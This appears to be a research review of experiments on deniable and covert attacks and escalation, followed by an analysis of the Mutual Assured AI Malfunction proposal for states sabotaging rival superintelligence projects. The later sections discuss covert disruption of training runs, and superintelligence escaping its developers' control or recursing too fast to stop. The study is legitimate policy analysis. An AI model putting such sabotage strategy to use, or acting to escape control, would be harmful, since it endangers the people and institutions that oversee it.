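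The cadets were also reluctant to hold a sponsor responsible for its insurgents' actions. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran. Only 7 percent did when Iranian-sponsored insurgents attacked, although 71 percent of the cadets given that scenario thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. The firebreak between cyber and armed force was weaker, since about a third of cadets wanted to answer a cyberattack with armed force.

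Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has surveyed political elites in the United States, India and Singapore. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, he found that these elites considered an action's visibility when judging its intensity. If two attacks do the same damage, the more visible one ranks higher on the escalation ladder. An attacker therefore has a reason to prefer quiet methods even when the target's leaders will soon know who was responsible.

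Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, also studied how national security professionals respond when an attack destroys a machine but harms nobody. Several groups planned a response to the downing of an American military aircraft, which was a drone for some groups and had a crew for others. The results supported his prediction that losing a drone leads to more restraint, because it causes less anger and creates less need to weaken the rival's forces. He got similar results in a survey of military officers.

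Lin-Greenberg cites two real incidents from 2015. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month. A government can also hide the loss of a drone more easily because it has no dead or captured pilot to explain. Sabotage that wrecks equipment in an empty building would be easier to hide for the same reason, whether or not it was a cyberattack.

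### The cyber-nuclear wargame

Survey participants answer alone and within minutes, whereas leaders in a crisis argue with advisers for hours. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tried to get closer to those conditions with a wargame for 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers told some teams that they had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both and some neither.

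Schneider and colleagues found that the vulnerable teams did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although many scholars had expected them to do so early for fear of losing control of the weapons. Secret access to the rival's system was more dangerous, because it made teams overconfident and led them to plan aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams sometimes let lower-level commanders or automated systems launch weapons, which made an accidental launch more likely.

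The game did not test attribution, but it suggests that uncertainty about who carried out an attack is not always dangerous. An unsure government may wait for more evidence, while one that is wrongly certain may retaliate against an innocent country. The game also shows how those with secret access can be tempted to do more than they would otherwise have dared.

Wargames produce less precise results than surveys because each team makes a single joint decision. With about 29 teams in each of the four groups, the share making a given choice would have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points between two groups to stand out clearly from chance. The players' discussions and written plans help make up for this by showing why they made their choices.

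### Why the results conflict

| Study | Participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Schneider | Almost 1,100 Americans | Weapon and damage | Less support for force after cyberattacks |
| Leal and Musgrave | Americans | Damage, attacker, target and motive | Harsher retaliation as damage grows |
| Shandler and colleagues | 1,848 people in three countries | Weapon and deaths | Both matter, by similar amounts |
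| Hedgecock and Sukin | Members of the public | Weapon, damage, certainty and timing | Covertness matters most |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | 735 cadets | Weapon and attacker | More escalation after deniable attacks, but milder retaliation |

The studies disagree partly because the attacks they describe range from stealing money to killing thousands. Whether certainty or harm seems to matter more depends on how widely the researchers vary each one. Suppose support for retaliation rises by 1 point for every 2 points of certainty, and by 5 points for every tenfold increase in deaths. Two surveys could then reach opposite conclusions and both be correct about the attacks they described. A survey that compares 50 with 100 percent certainty, and 10 with 100 deaths, will find that certainty matters five times as much as deaths. One that compares 90 with 100 percent certainty, and 10 with 10,000 deaths,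 will find that deaths matter three times as much as certainty.

The studies also measure retaliation differently, which can greatly affect their results. In the SolarWinds poll, 42 percent of participants preferred an offensive response, another 42 percent preferred sanctions and 9 percent preferred a public denunciation. A researcher could report that 42, 84 or 93 percent wanted to retaliate, depending on which responses count as retaliation. If participants are asked about retaliation of any kind, support may be high whatever the damage, while support for airstrikes has more room to vary with the damage.

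Participants also fill in details that researchers leave out. Someone who reads only that a cyberattack killed thousands may assume that the government is unsure who did it. The apparent effect of the weapon may then be partly an effect of uncertainty. Hedgecock and Sukin varied certainty separately, so they could distinguish the two effects. This makes their design the most useful of these for a government deciding how well to hide an attack.

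Vignettes usually present the attacker's identity, or the government's certainty about it, as fact, but in a real crisis people may not believe what they are told. After the SolarWinds intrusion, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia while President Trump said the news media had exaggerated the problem. Shandler and colleagues cite research by Kreps and Debak Das finding that agreement between the two political parties about who was responsible partly made up for the public's doubts. An announcement that investigators are 90 percent certain may therefore persuade far fewer people if the opposition disputes it.

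### Applying the results to AI

The attacks in these experiments hit trains, aircraft, soldiers and other familiar targets. Sabotage of an AI data center might kill nobody and still destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Leal and Musgrave's results suggest that Americans would take such a loss about as seriously as several deaths. But the most important harm might be a lost lead over a rival, which ordinary people cannot see and experts may dispute. The attacked country's leaders could then want to retaliate much more than their public does, the reverse of the situation in which secrecy protects leaders from public pressure to retaliate.

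Most of the participants were also American. The results are a reasonable guide to how the American public might respond to an attack on an American company's data center, but a poor one to how China would respond to an attack on a Chinese data center. Shandler and colleagues found large differences even among three democracies, and the Chinese government has much more control over what its public learns about an attack.

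## Experiments on claiming or denying an attack

Participants in the experiments on attack type and certainty usually learned who had attacked, or how sure their government was, but not what the accused state said. Other researchers have varied the accused state's response. Carson's argument about saving face works best when the public knows nothing, as in Korea, but governments also deny acts that nearly everyone attributes to them. China denied that the balloon that drifted across the United States in 2023 was for spying, and Pakistan has denied that its soldiers fought in Kashmir. Such a denial might still calm the public in the target country, or it might convince nobody and reduce the attacker's influence.

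### An explosion at a NATO base

In *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, Pischedda and Cheon report an experiment they ran in May 2022 with 854 US residents. Participants read about a fictional explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was sending weapons to Ukraine. President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but could not rule out an accident. Russia claimed responsibility in one version of the story and denied it in the other.

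People who read the denial were less willing to stop sending weapons. They were about as likely as the others to support an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine or a war against Russian forces there. If real publics react this way, an attacker that denies responsibility loses leverage without gaining protection from retaliation.

Pischedda and Cheon suggest two reasons for the lost leverage. The target may think that an attacker unwilling to admit what it did is also unwilling to risk anything worse. The target may also see the denial as dishonest, and so doubt that the attacks would stop if it gave in. Some readers may instead have believed the explosion was an accident, which would mean there was no threat to give in to. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does rule out confusion about the demand as a cause, because both versions included Putin's warning.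 An attacker that had issued no warning might lose even more leverage by denying the attack.

The finding on escalation is less certain, because researchers can easily miss a modest effect in a survey of this size. If public support for an airstrike were 50 percent after a claim and 45 percent after a denial, researchers with about 427 people reading each version would miss the difference about two times in three.

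### Tankers in the Persian Gulf

Bloch and McManus (2024) found in *Denying the Obvious* that a denial reduces support for escalation. In their main experiment, 954 Americans read that warships had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them. Independent observers said the warships looked Iranian. Iran's foreign minister then either claimed responsibility or denied any involvement.

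Participants rated four possible responses: public condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes, and a declaration of war followed by an invasion. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The denial lowered the score by almost 14 points. It reduced average support for an airstrike by 22 percent and for war by 19 percent, both larger proportional drops than for condemnation or sanctions.

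In a repeat of the experiment with 477 people, the attacker was Qatar, a friendlier country. The denial lowered the score by about 20 points, roughly 50% more than before. Americans apparently found it easier to believe that Qatar was innocent.

In a third experiment, 492 people read about an attack with far stronger evidence of Iran's responsibility. Sailors on several ships had identified the attackers, the US government had released satellite images, and foreign intelligence agencies and journalists had found that Iran's leaders gave the order. The denial lowered the score by only 3 points, less than a quarter of the original effect. This drop was not statistically significant at the 95 percent confidence level that Bloch and McManus had set before collecting the data. Based on the figures in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about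 6 points to none, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the first and third experiments.

The denial significantly reduced support only for condemnation and sanctions. With this much evidence, its effect on support for airstrikes and war was too small to distinguish from chance, which is close to what Pischedda and Cheon found.

But the strength of the evidence cannot explain their result. Their story left open the possibility of an accident, so Russia's denial should have been easier to believe than Iran's. Russia's nuclear weapons are a more likely explanation. Many Americans may oppose attacking Russia whatever it says, which leaves less support for a denial to reduce. Bloch and McManus expect denials to have less effect when the attacker is militarily strong, for much the same reason. The difference in targets may also have mattered, since the explosion happened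 at a base in Poland, while the tankers were American.

Both pairs of researchers compared claiming an attack with flatly denying it. Bloch and McManus expect that silence, or a refusal to confirm or deny, would calm people less than a denial would, because it may sound like an admission. They did not test this, so their results apply more directly to Russia's denials over Ukraine than to Israel's silence over al-Kibar.

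### Doubt, reputation and insult

A denial might reduce demands for retaliation in three ways. The simplest is that some people believe it and do not want to punish the wrong country. They may believe it because they distrust their government and the news media, or because they oppose military action and look for reasons to doubt the case for it.

The second concerns reputation. Bloch and McManus compare the target to a professor who forbids students to read other material in class. The professor can ignore a student reading on a phone, because the others may assume that the professor has not noticed, but a student who holds up a newspaper is harder to ignore. Similarly, when an attacker claims responsibility, the target's public may feel that doing nothing would invite more attacks. A denial gives the target's government a chance to ignore the attack.

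The third is insult. People feel humiliated when they think someone meant to lower their standing, and an attacker that takes the trouble to deny an attack may seem less disrespectful. An obvious lie could itself be insulting, but Bloch and McManus expected most people who saw through it to understand that it had another purpose.

To compare these explanations, they asked participants how sure they were of the attacker's identity, how much doing nothing would hurt American credibility, and how insulted they felt. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief or feeling. In the first experiment, doubt about who was responsible accounted for 32 percent of the drop in support for escalation, or more than 4 of the 14 points. Reduced concern about reputation accounted for 22 percent and reduced insult for 10 percent. When Qatar was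 the attacker, the share due to doubt rose to 60 percent, and reputation accounted for 23 percent. In the third experiment, doubt and reputation had a measurable effect, but insult did not.

These shares are rough because the researchers could randomly assign the denial but not doubt or insult, and doubt, reputation and insult may influence each other. One calculation in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* allows for that influence and puts the share due to doubt in the first experiment at 21 percent. Another adjusts for participants' age, income and party instead of their attitudes, and puts it at 46 percent. In both calculations doubt has the largest share, followed by reputation and then insult.

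In the first experiment, denials created more doubt among people who distrust the news, as expected if distrust explains the doubt, but Bloch and McManus found no consistent pattern across all three experiments. Hawks and nationalists reacted to denials much as other people did, which the researchers take as a sign that the results may hold in other countries, though they surveyed only Americans. They also expect denials to become more effective as political polarization grows and AI-generated fakes make people less willing to trust real evidence.

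Leaders may react differently from the public because they usually have better evidence. Bloch and McManus expect doubt to matter less to leaders than to voters, and reputation and insult to matter at least as much. If so, a denial loses much of its direct effect on leaders, since doubt was the largest part of the effect in the first two experiments. The participants in the third experiment had the strongest evidence, so they are probably the best stand-in for officials. The denial still reduced their concern about reputation by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, but it barely changed what they wanted the government to do.

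### Proxies and cyberattacks

A state can also prepare for a denial by choosing a weapon or an ally that makes the denial easier to sustain. In their experiment with West Point cadets, Sukin and Hedgecock varied the weapon and how closely the attacker was tied to Iran. The cadets never learned whether Iran had claimed or denied the attack, so the experiment tests the effect of deniability but not of a denial itself.

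Sukin and Hedgecock's two findings, more frequent escalation but milder retaliation, are compatible because a response counts as escalation only if it is more severe than the attack it answers. On a ladder with ten rungs, a government that answers a rung 2 attack at rung 4 has escalated, while one that answers a rung 9 attack at rung 8 has not, even though the second response uses much more force than the first.

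The evidence for more frequent escalation is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that 27.5 percent of cadets escalated after an attack by insurgents and 13.5 percent after one by Iran's army. But the way they coded escalation, which exaggerated the gap between cyberattacks and armed attacks, also distorts this comparison, because it left cadets no way to escalate after an armed attack by the army:

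| Attack | Share of random choices that would count as escalation | Share of cadets who escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Army, armed | 0% | 0% |
| Army, cyber | 29% | About 27% |
| Sponsored insurgents, armed | 29% | 9% |
| Sponsored insurgents, cyber | 43% | 54% |

The 27 percent figure assumes that equal numbers of cadets read about each kind of attack by the army. If cadets chose at random, they would escalate on average 14 percent of the time against the army and 36 percent of the time against sponsored insurgents. The coding could therefore explain the whole difference in escalation between these two attackers.

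Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that cadets had fewer ways to escalate after a more serious attack, but argue that this is also true in reality, because escalation has an upper limit. That is reasonable for a nuclear war but less convincing for an attack with a dozen casualties, since the United States could have responded to an attack by Iran's army by bombing many more targets than Iran had hit. The cadets' options did not distinguish between a small armed attack on Iran and a large one.

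The share of cadets who chose any cyber or armed response avoids this problem. A majority did so in every group. The share was about 10 percentage points higher after an attack by insurgents with no named sponsor than after one by Iran's army, and about 5 points higher when Iran sponsored the insurgents. It was about 6 points higher after a cyber attack than after an armed one. Chance could explain the 5- and 6-point differences. Deniability therefore did not make a military response less likely, and may have made it slightly more likely.

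The evidence for milder retaliation is stronger. Cadets chose the most severe option, an armed attack on a state, about 8 percentage points less often after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, and they were even less likely to choose it against Iran when insurgents were used. When the insurgents had no named sponsor, 72 percent of cadets wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and only 8 percent against the state they thought most likely to be behind them.

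Few cadets explained their choice by saying that Iran could deny involvement. One did write that "we cannot necessarily prove this" and that their side would look "in the wrong" for attacking Iran. Far more cadets wrote about proportionality, or about deterring the insurgents without starting a larger war. The cadets may have held back mainly because a cyberattack or a raid by insurgents seemed less serious, rather than because Iran could deny involvement.

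Williamson (2024), in *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?*, used three surveys to study how Americans respond to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, he found that people blamed a state less when a proxy carried out the attack, but wanted forceful retaliation against the proxy just as much as they would have against the state.

In *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises*, Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues looked for the same protection in real crises. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, Wilkenfeld's team found that escalation was more likely when a state used a proxy, even if the proxy's first move was nonviolent. But states may tend to use proxies in their most bitter disputes, which would be more likely to escalate anyway.

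### Why targets blame more readily than their allies

A state that attacks without claiming responsibility may want the target to know who did it and other countries to remain unsure. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) examines how both could happen. In 2007 Estonian leaders accused Russia of a wave of cyberattacks, but officials from other NATO countries declined to name a culprit. In 2019 the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman. Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient, even after U.S. officials tried hard to persuade them.

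The usual explanation is that the target has secret intelligence it cannot share, but these countries are close allies that share a great deal of intelligence. Pischedda and colleagues propose that anger also contributes. Angry people feel more certain, want someone to blame, and pay less attention to evidence that points to someone else. The target's citizens and leaders are more likely to be angry than people in a country that wasn't attacked.

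In December 2019 the researchers had 402 Americans read a story about a terrorist attack that caused hundreds of casualties. In the story, intelligence and media reports pointed to a fictional group, the Sons of Freedom. The story said the attack took place either in "your country" or in "a foreign country," and that the group either had or had not claimed it.

When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 percent of people in the target country blamed the group and were at least somewhat confident in doing so, compared with 34 percent of those reading about a foreign country. When the group had claimed the attack, blame did not differ significantly between the two sets of people. About 33 percent of people in the target country named anger as their main feeling, compared with 20 percent of those reading about a foreign country, and anger accounted for about a quarter of the gap in blame.

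Only about 100 people read each version, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 points. The experiment measured how confident people were, not how quickly they reached a conclusion. Angry people may well reach one sooner if they stop looking for evidence, but participants in the target country did not finish the survey any faster than the others.

This helps an attacker that wants to send a message, because the target can identify the sender while its allies hesitate to join in retaliation. It also makes staying silent riskier, since an angry public may blame a suspect without good evidence. Pischedda and Cheon cite the USS Maine, an American warship that sank in Cuba in 1898. "Remember the Maine" became a rallying cry for war with Spain, although it was unclear whether Spain was responsible. But leaders can resist such pressure. After a suicide bombing killed 17 sailors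 on the USS Cole in 2000, Presidents Clinton and Bush suspected al Qaeda but did not retaliate, because they lacked conclusive evidence.

### How the results fit together

| Study | Comparison | Concessions | Likelihood of a response | Intensity of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pischedda and Cheon | Russia denies or claims an explosion | Less willingness after a denial | Not measured separately | No significant difference in support for an airstrike or war |
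| Bloch and McManus, limited evidence | Iran or Qatar denies or claims an attack | Not tested | Less support for every response after a denial | Less support for airstrikes and war |
| Bloch and McManus, strong evidence | Iran denies or claims an attack | Not tested | Slightly less support for condemnation and sanctions | No clear difference in support for airstrikes or war |
| Sukin and Hedgecock | Cyberattacks and proxies, or open armed attacks | Not tested | More escalation as coded; a military response at least as likely | Fewer armed attacks on a state |
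| Williamson | Proxies or the states that sponsor them | Not tested | As much demand for force | Less blame for the sponsor |

Deniability reduced support for retaliation in the tanker experiments but not in the experiment on cadets. The cadets could retaliate against the insurgents without deciding how much Iran was to blame, which may explain the difference. People who doubted that Iran had sunk the tankers had no one else to punish, so their doubts made them less willing to retaliate at all. If this explanation is right, denial should protect a state most when its own agents carry out the attack and leave weak evidence. A state that acts through a proxy should expect retaliation against the proxy.

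Public evidence also matters more than the choice between claiming and denying. In the Iranian tanker experiments, a denial made a difference of almost 14 points when observers had only seen ships that looked Iranian, and about 3 when the proof was overwhelming. An attacker may face weak evidence at first and overwhelming proof later, as investigators publish their findings. A denial might then restrain the target's public for the first few days but do little a month later, although nobody has yet tested how its effect changes over time.

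The finding that denial reduces an attacker's leverage is the least certain in the table because it comes from one experiment about one demand. It matters only to an attacker that wants a concession. A state that sabotages a machine to gain six months gets the delay whether or not its rival becomes more willing to negotiate, so it loses little by denying the attack. If it wants the rival to abandon the whole program, a denial that lowers the risk of retaliation may also make the rival less likely to give in.

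## Secret sabotage first: the escalation ladder of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage has to delay a rival's dangerous AI project and persuade the rival to abandon it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published the proposal in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

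Mutual Assured AI Malfunction concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. A state that controlled such a system might develop weapons its rivals could not counter, or even find a way around their nuclear forces. If the state lost control, the system might threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not its developers can control the result. A promise to use the system peacefully would be hard to believe and would not reduce the danger of losing control.

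Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the proposal is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage threatening AI projects anyway, and they want governments to make this standoff more stable. Their essay in Time magazine, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, suggested that Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same if the United States were ahead.

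The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the main difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable an AI project before it is finished.

### From spying to war

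The proposal arranges the possible attacks on a ladder with five rungs.

| Rung | What the attacker does | What the target is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what the rival is building and how far it has got | Nothing, unless it catches a spy or an intruder |
| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to make training go badly | An unexplained fault or a disappointing model |
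| Overt cyberattack | Disables something a data center depends on, such as cooling or power | An attack, but perhaps not its author |
| Kinetic attack | Damages AI facilities with physical force | An attack and, after a large bombardment, its author |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | A general conflict |

Espionage comes first because the attacker has to know which project is dangerous and where it is vulnerable. Spying does not slow a project down, so a government that is alarmed enough turns to covert sabotage, which the proposal compares to Stuxnet. If the sabotage does too little damage, the government can attack more visibly. If the rival repairs its equipment and carries on, some leaders may consider bombing, on the grounds that letting one state risk dominating or destroying the world would be worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought bombing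 would probably be unnecessary, and they reserved broader hostilities for dire circumstances.

David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that escalating in steps also gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether harsher measures are needed.

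On the third rung, "overt" means only that people can see there has been an attack. The attacker does not have to admit responsibility. If it disables a cooling system and stays silent, others may not know who did it. A state could therefore climb three rungs, and perhaps four, without acknowledging anything.

Delaney's list of possible attacks includes unattributed sabotage of data centers, ranging from cut cables to explosions set by hired criminals. Such an explosion is more violent than an overt cyberattack but could be harder to trace. A single ladder cannot rank attacks by both severity and openness, and Kahn's ladder had much the same problem.

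### The case for starting in secret

Training a large AI model can take thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and faults are common. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a saboteur could disguise an attack as one of these faults and disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout." Frequent centrifuge breakdowns at Natanz offered similar cover.

Secret sabotage would also depart less from what governments already do. Hendrycks and Khoja write that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax." Delaney thinks physical strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, while cyberattacks are already normal.

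*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Karl Mueller, who co-wrote RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden, but that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

AI developers can limit the damage from a hidden attack. According to MIRI, they measure a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a version saved before the attack began. If a lab noticed sabotage after two weeks and lost only those two weeks of work, the attacker would have to succeed 13 times to cause a six-month delay, against engineers who were looking harder each time.

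Abecassis has seen this happen in tabletop exercises, where players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He had not yet seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he cautioned that he had seen only a limited number of games.

Mutual sabotage may not help the side that is behind. Suppose the leader needs 10 months to reach superintelligence and its rival needs 16. If sabotage cuts both sides' speed by a fifth, they will need 12.5 and 20 months, and the gap will grow from 6 months to 7.5.

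A delay could still give the two sides time to negotiate. Assuming the United States is in the lead, Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney gets this figure by multiplying a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then sabotage American projects enough to cause such a delay, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war.

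### A public threat and a hidden attack

MAIM can deter a government only if that government expects sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it and know that the other knows. They also want both sides to understand the escalation ladder, so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. Yet the target of successful covert sabotage may never recognize it as an attack. A lab whose model turns out badly may fix its software and try again, unaware that it has crossed a rival's threshold.

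A public policy can explain an unacknowledged attack if the target knows it was attacked. Assad could work out from the Begin doctrine why Israel had bombed his reactor, but he could also see the ruins and reportedly received a private message. The managers of a sabotaged training run might see no damage and receive no message, so they might not realize they had been attacked.

A government can learn from a policy alone who might attack it, why, and what it would have to do to avoid an attack, but not whether an attack has begun or whether the rival thinks the government has already gone too far. It also cannot judge the rival's resolve from words alone, or from sabotage it has not noticed.

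A well-known policy of sabotage may also make the target see attacks where there are none. A state that had announced such a policy but never carried it out could be blamed for a rival's accidental faults. Suppose a lab has ten serious faults a year by chance, and saboteurs cause two more that look the same. A government that treated every fault as a warning would be wrong five times out of six, while one that treated them all as accidents would miss both attacks.

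In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticize MAIM partly because states may not be able to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution," since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur is.

This is a good answer when a government is deciding whether to start. Suppose a project would cost 30 points, be worth 100 if it succeeded, and have a 60 percent chance of success, so the government can expect to gain 30. If it thinks sabotage would reduce the chance of success to 25 percent, it should expect to lose 5, so it has reason not to begin. The government needs to believe that sabotage would work, but it doesn't need to know who would do it.

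The threat is weaker once the project is under way. If the government has spent 25 of the 30 points, finishing takes only 5 more, and a 25 percent chance of winning 100 is well worth that. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still have to spend heavily on protecting the project, and that refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and justify stronger measures.

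Another of their replies fits secrecy less well. They write that if all other communication fails, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." Delaney agrees that gradual escalation could show where a state's limits are. For the message to get through, the target has to notice the attack, connect it with something it did, and have a fair idea of who was responsible. That is much more likely after an overt cyberattack than after covert sabotage. Covert sabotage can delay the target, but a state that wants to send a message has to go at least one rung higher or explain itself.

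The saboteur could explain itself privately to the rival's leaders, who could then give way without a public humiliation, as in Kurizaki's model. But any government could take credit for a rival's accident, and proving the claim might expose the method, a common problem with cyber weapons. Delaney suggests that even an unproven claim might be useful. If China said it had hidden malicious code in American AI models, American officials might be afraid to rely on those models for military work, even if the claim was false.

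Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. They expect other governments to accept this argument as they come to understand the danger. States could then justify sabotage openly. But secret attacks would do little to establish such a norm if Perina is right that unacknowledged acts cannot help create customary law.

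### A red line inside a laboratory

Above all, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to enforce a threshold at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. They distinguish this from people using AI to help with their research. A state that started a recursion might pull far ahead of its rivals or lose control of the result.

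MIRI argues that a red line, a threshold that triggers a response, must meet three conditions. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, other states must be able to tell when it has been crossed, and both sides must understand where it is. AI research may become automated gradually, with no single step large enough to justify an attack. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training and testing it, so even they may not know in advance what it will be able to do.

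It would be harder to detect when research becomes "fully automated" than when an army breaks Schelling's "no gas" limit, although both limits sound different in kind from the alternatives. Poison gas was hard to miss on a battlefield. From outside a laboratory, research in which people approve one decision in a hundred would look much like research in which they approve none.

The line may also come very late. Abecassis worries that a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. They add that if those projections are wrong, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line.

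MIRI considers the proposal's plan for obtaining those inspections circular. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. MIRI warns that this would replace *deterrence by denial*, which works by making a project likely to fail, with *deterrence by punishment*, which harms the rival even if its project succeeds and often carries a greater risk of escalation.

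Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centers. Other states could monitor this more easily, though they would give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. An earlier line would also reduce the need for secrecy, because a government could publicly identify a facility and explain its objection.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws also rely on words like "reasonable." Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless, and they want governments to keep discussing what they would and would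 not tolerate.

They are right that a vague line can deter, although rivals may have left the power grid alone for other reasons. But if the grid failed, everyone would know, and the American government could say why it was responding. In MAIM's early stages, however, a government may be unsure where the line is, whether it has crossed it, and whether it has already been attacked for doing so. It could learn from enforcement more easily if either the rule were clear or the response were visible.

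### Sabotage based on mistaken intelligence

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals will often misjudge each other's progress. Governments can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in sudden jumps, and spies would have to follow many labs at once.

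Arnold gives examples of a false alarm and a missed threat. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a threat, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new kind of model until China was too far ahead to stop. Because missing a real threat could be disastrous, a nervous government may attack on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, may attack first.

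Mistakes could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their job. Suppose that 10 of 200 AI projects are dangerous. If the agencies flag nine of those ten, but also a tenth of the harmless projects, they will flag 28 projects, 19 of them harmless.

Secrecy makes such mistakes less likely to escalate but harder to correct. A government that did not notice the sabotage of a harmless project would have no reason to retaliate, but it also could not protest, explain the project's purpose, or invite inspectors. The attacker might then see the lab repeat the failed training run and take this as proof of dangerous intentions.

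The espionage MAIM requires could raise tensions. Arnold notes that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to overtake it. An intruder could also use access to a computer network for sabotage later, so a lab that discovers a spy may reasonably fear an attack. Delaney adds that AI systems are closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on them may seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

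Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage even without MAIM, which would at least give them inspections, agreed limits and an escalation ladder to follow. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees greater danger in adopting the threat of sabotage as a doctrine. He repeats the warning he gave with Rehman and Mueller that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

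Both arguments have some merit. Governments did not need MAIM to sabotage nuclear programs, and they would not need it to sabotage AI. But officials who have prepared attacks, agreed on a threshold and announced that they will enforce it may find it harder to wait for better evidence. Inspections would make waiting easier, but they need more cooperation from the rival than any other part of the proposal.

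### How long could the standoff last?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) study a similar scenario, which they call "Threat of Sabotage," where AI development stays slow because every country expects its rivals to interfere with anything dangerous. They do not know how likely or stable this scenario would be. They think its stability would depend mainly on how well countries can see each other's projects, how effectively they can sabotage them, and each country's *breakout time*, the time it would need to advance secretly beyond what others permit.

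Suppose a country's breakout time is six months. Rivals that need three months to detect the project and two to disable it can stop it in time, unless better algorithms cut the breakout time to four months. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen the breakout time again by dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as earlier arms treaties required states to destroy warships and missiles. Countries could also allow more monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies did by permitting reconnaissance flights.

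Labs would need enough security to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not so much that rival states could no longer watch or sabotage them. Defenses that stop some hackers but admit others are hard to design.

Barnett and Scher also ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other for long. A method may stop working once the target discovers it, so the attacker may eventually run out of effective methods. A state that begins with covert sabotage could therefore use up some of its best methods without sending a message, and have fewer left when it wanted to make a threat.

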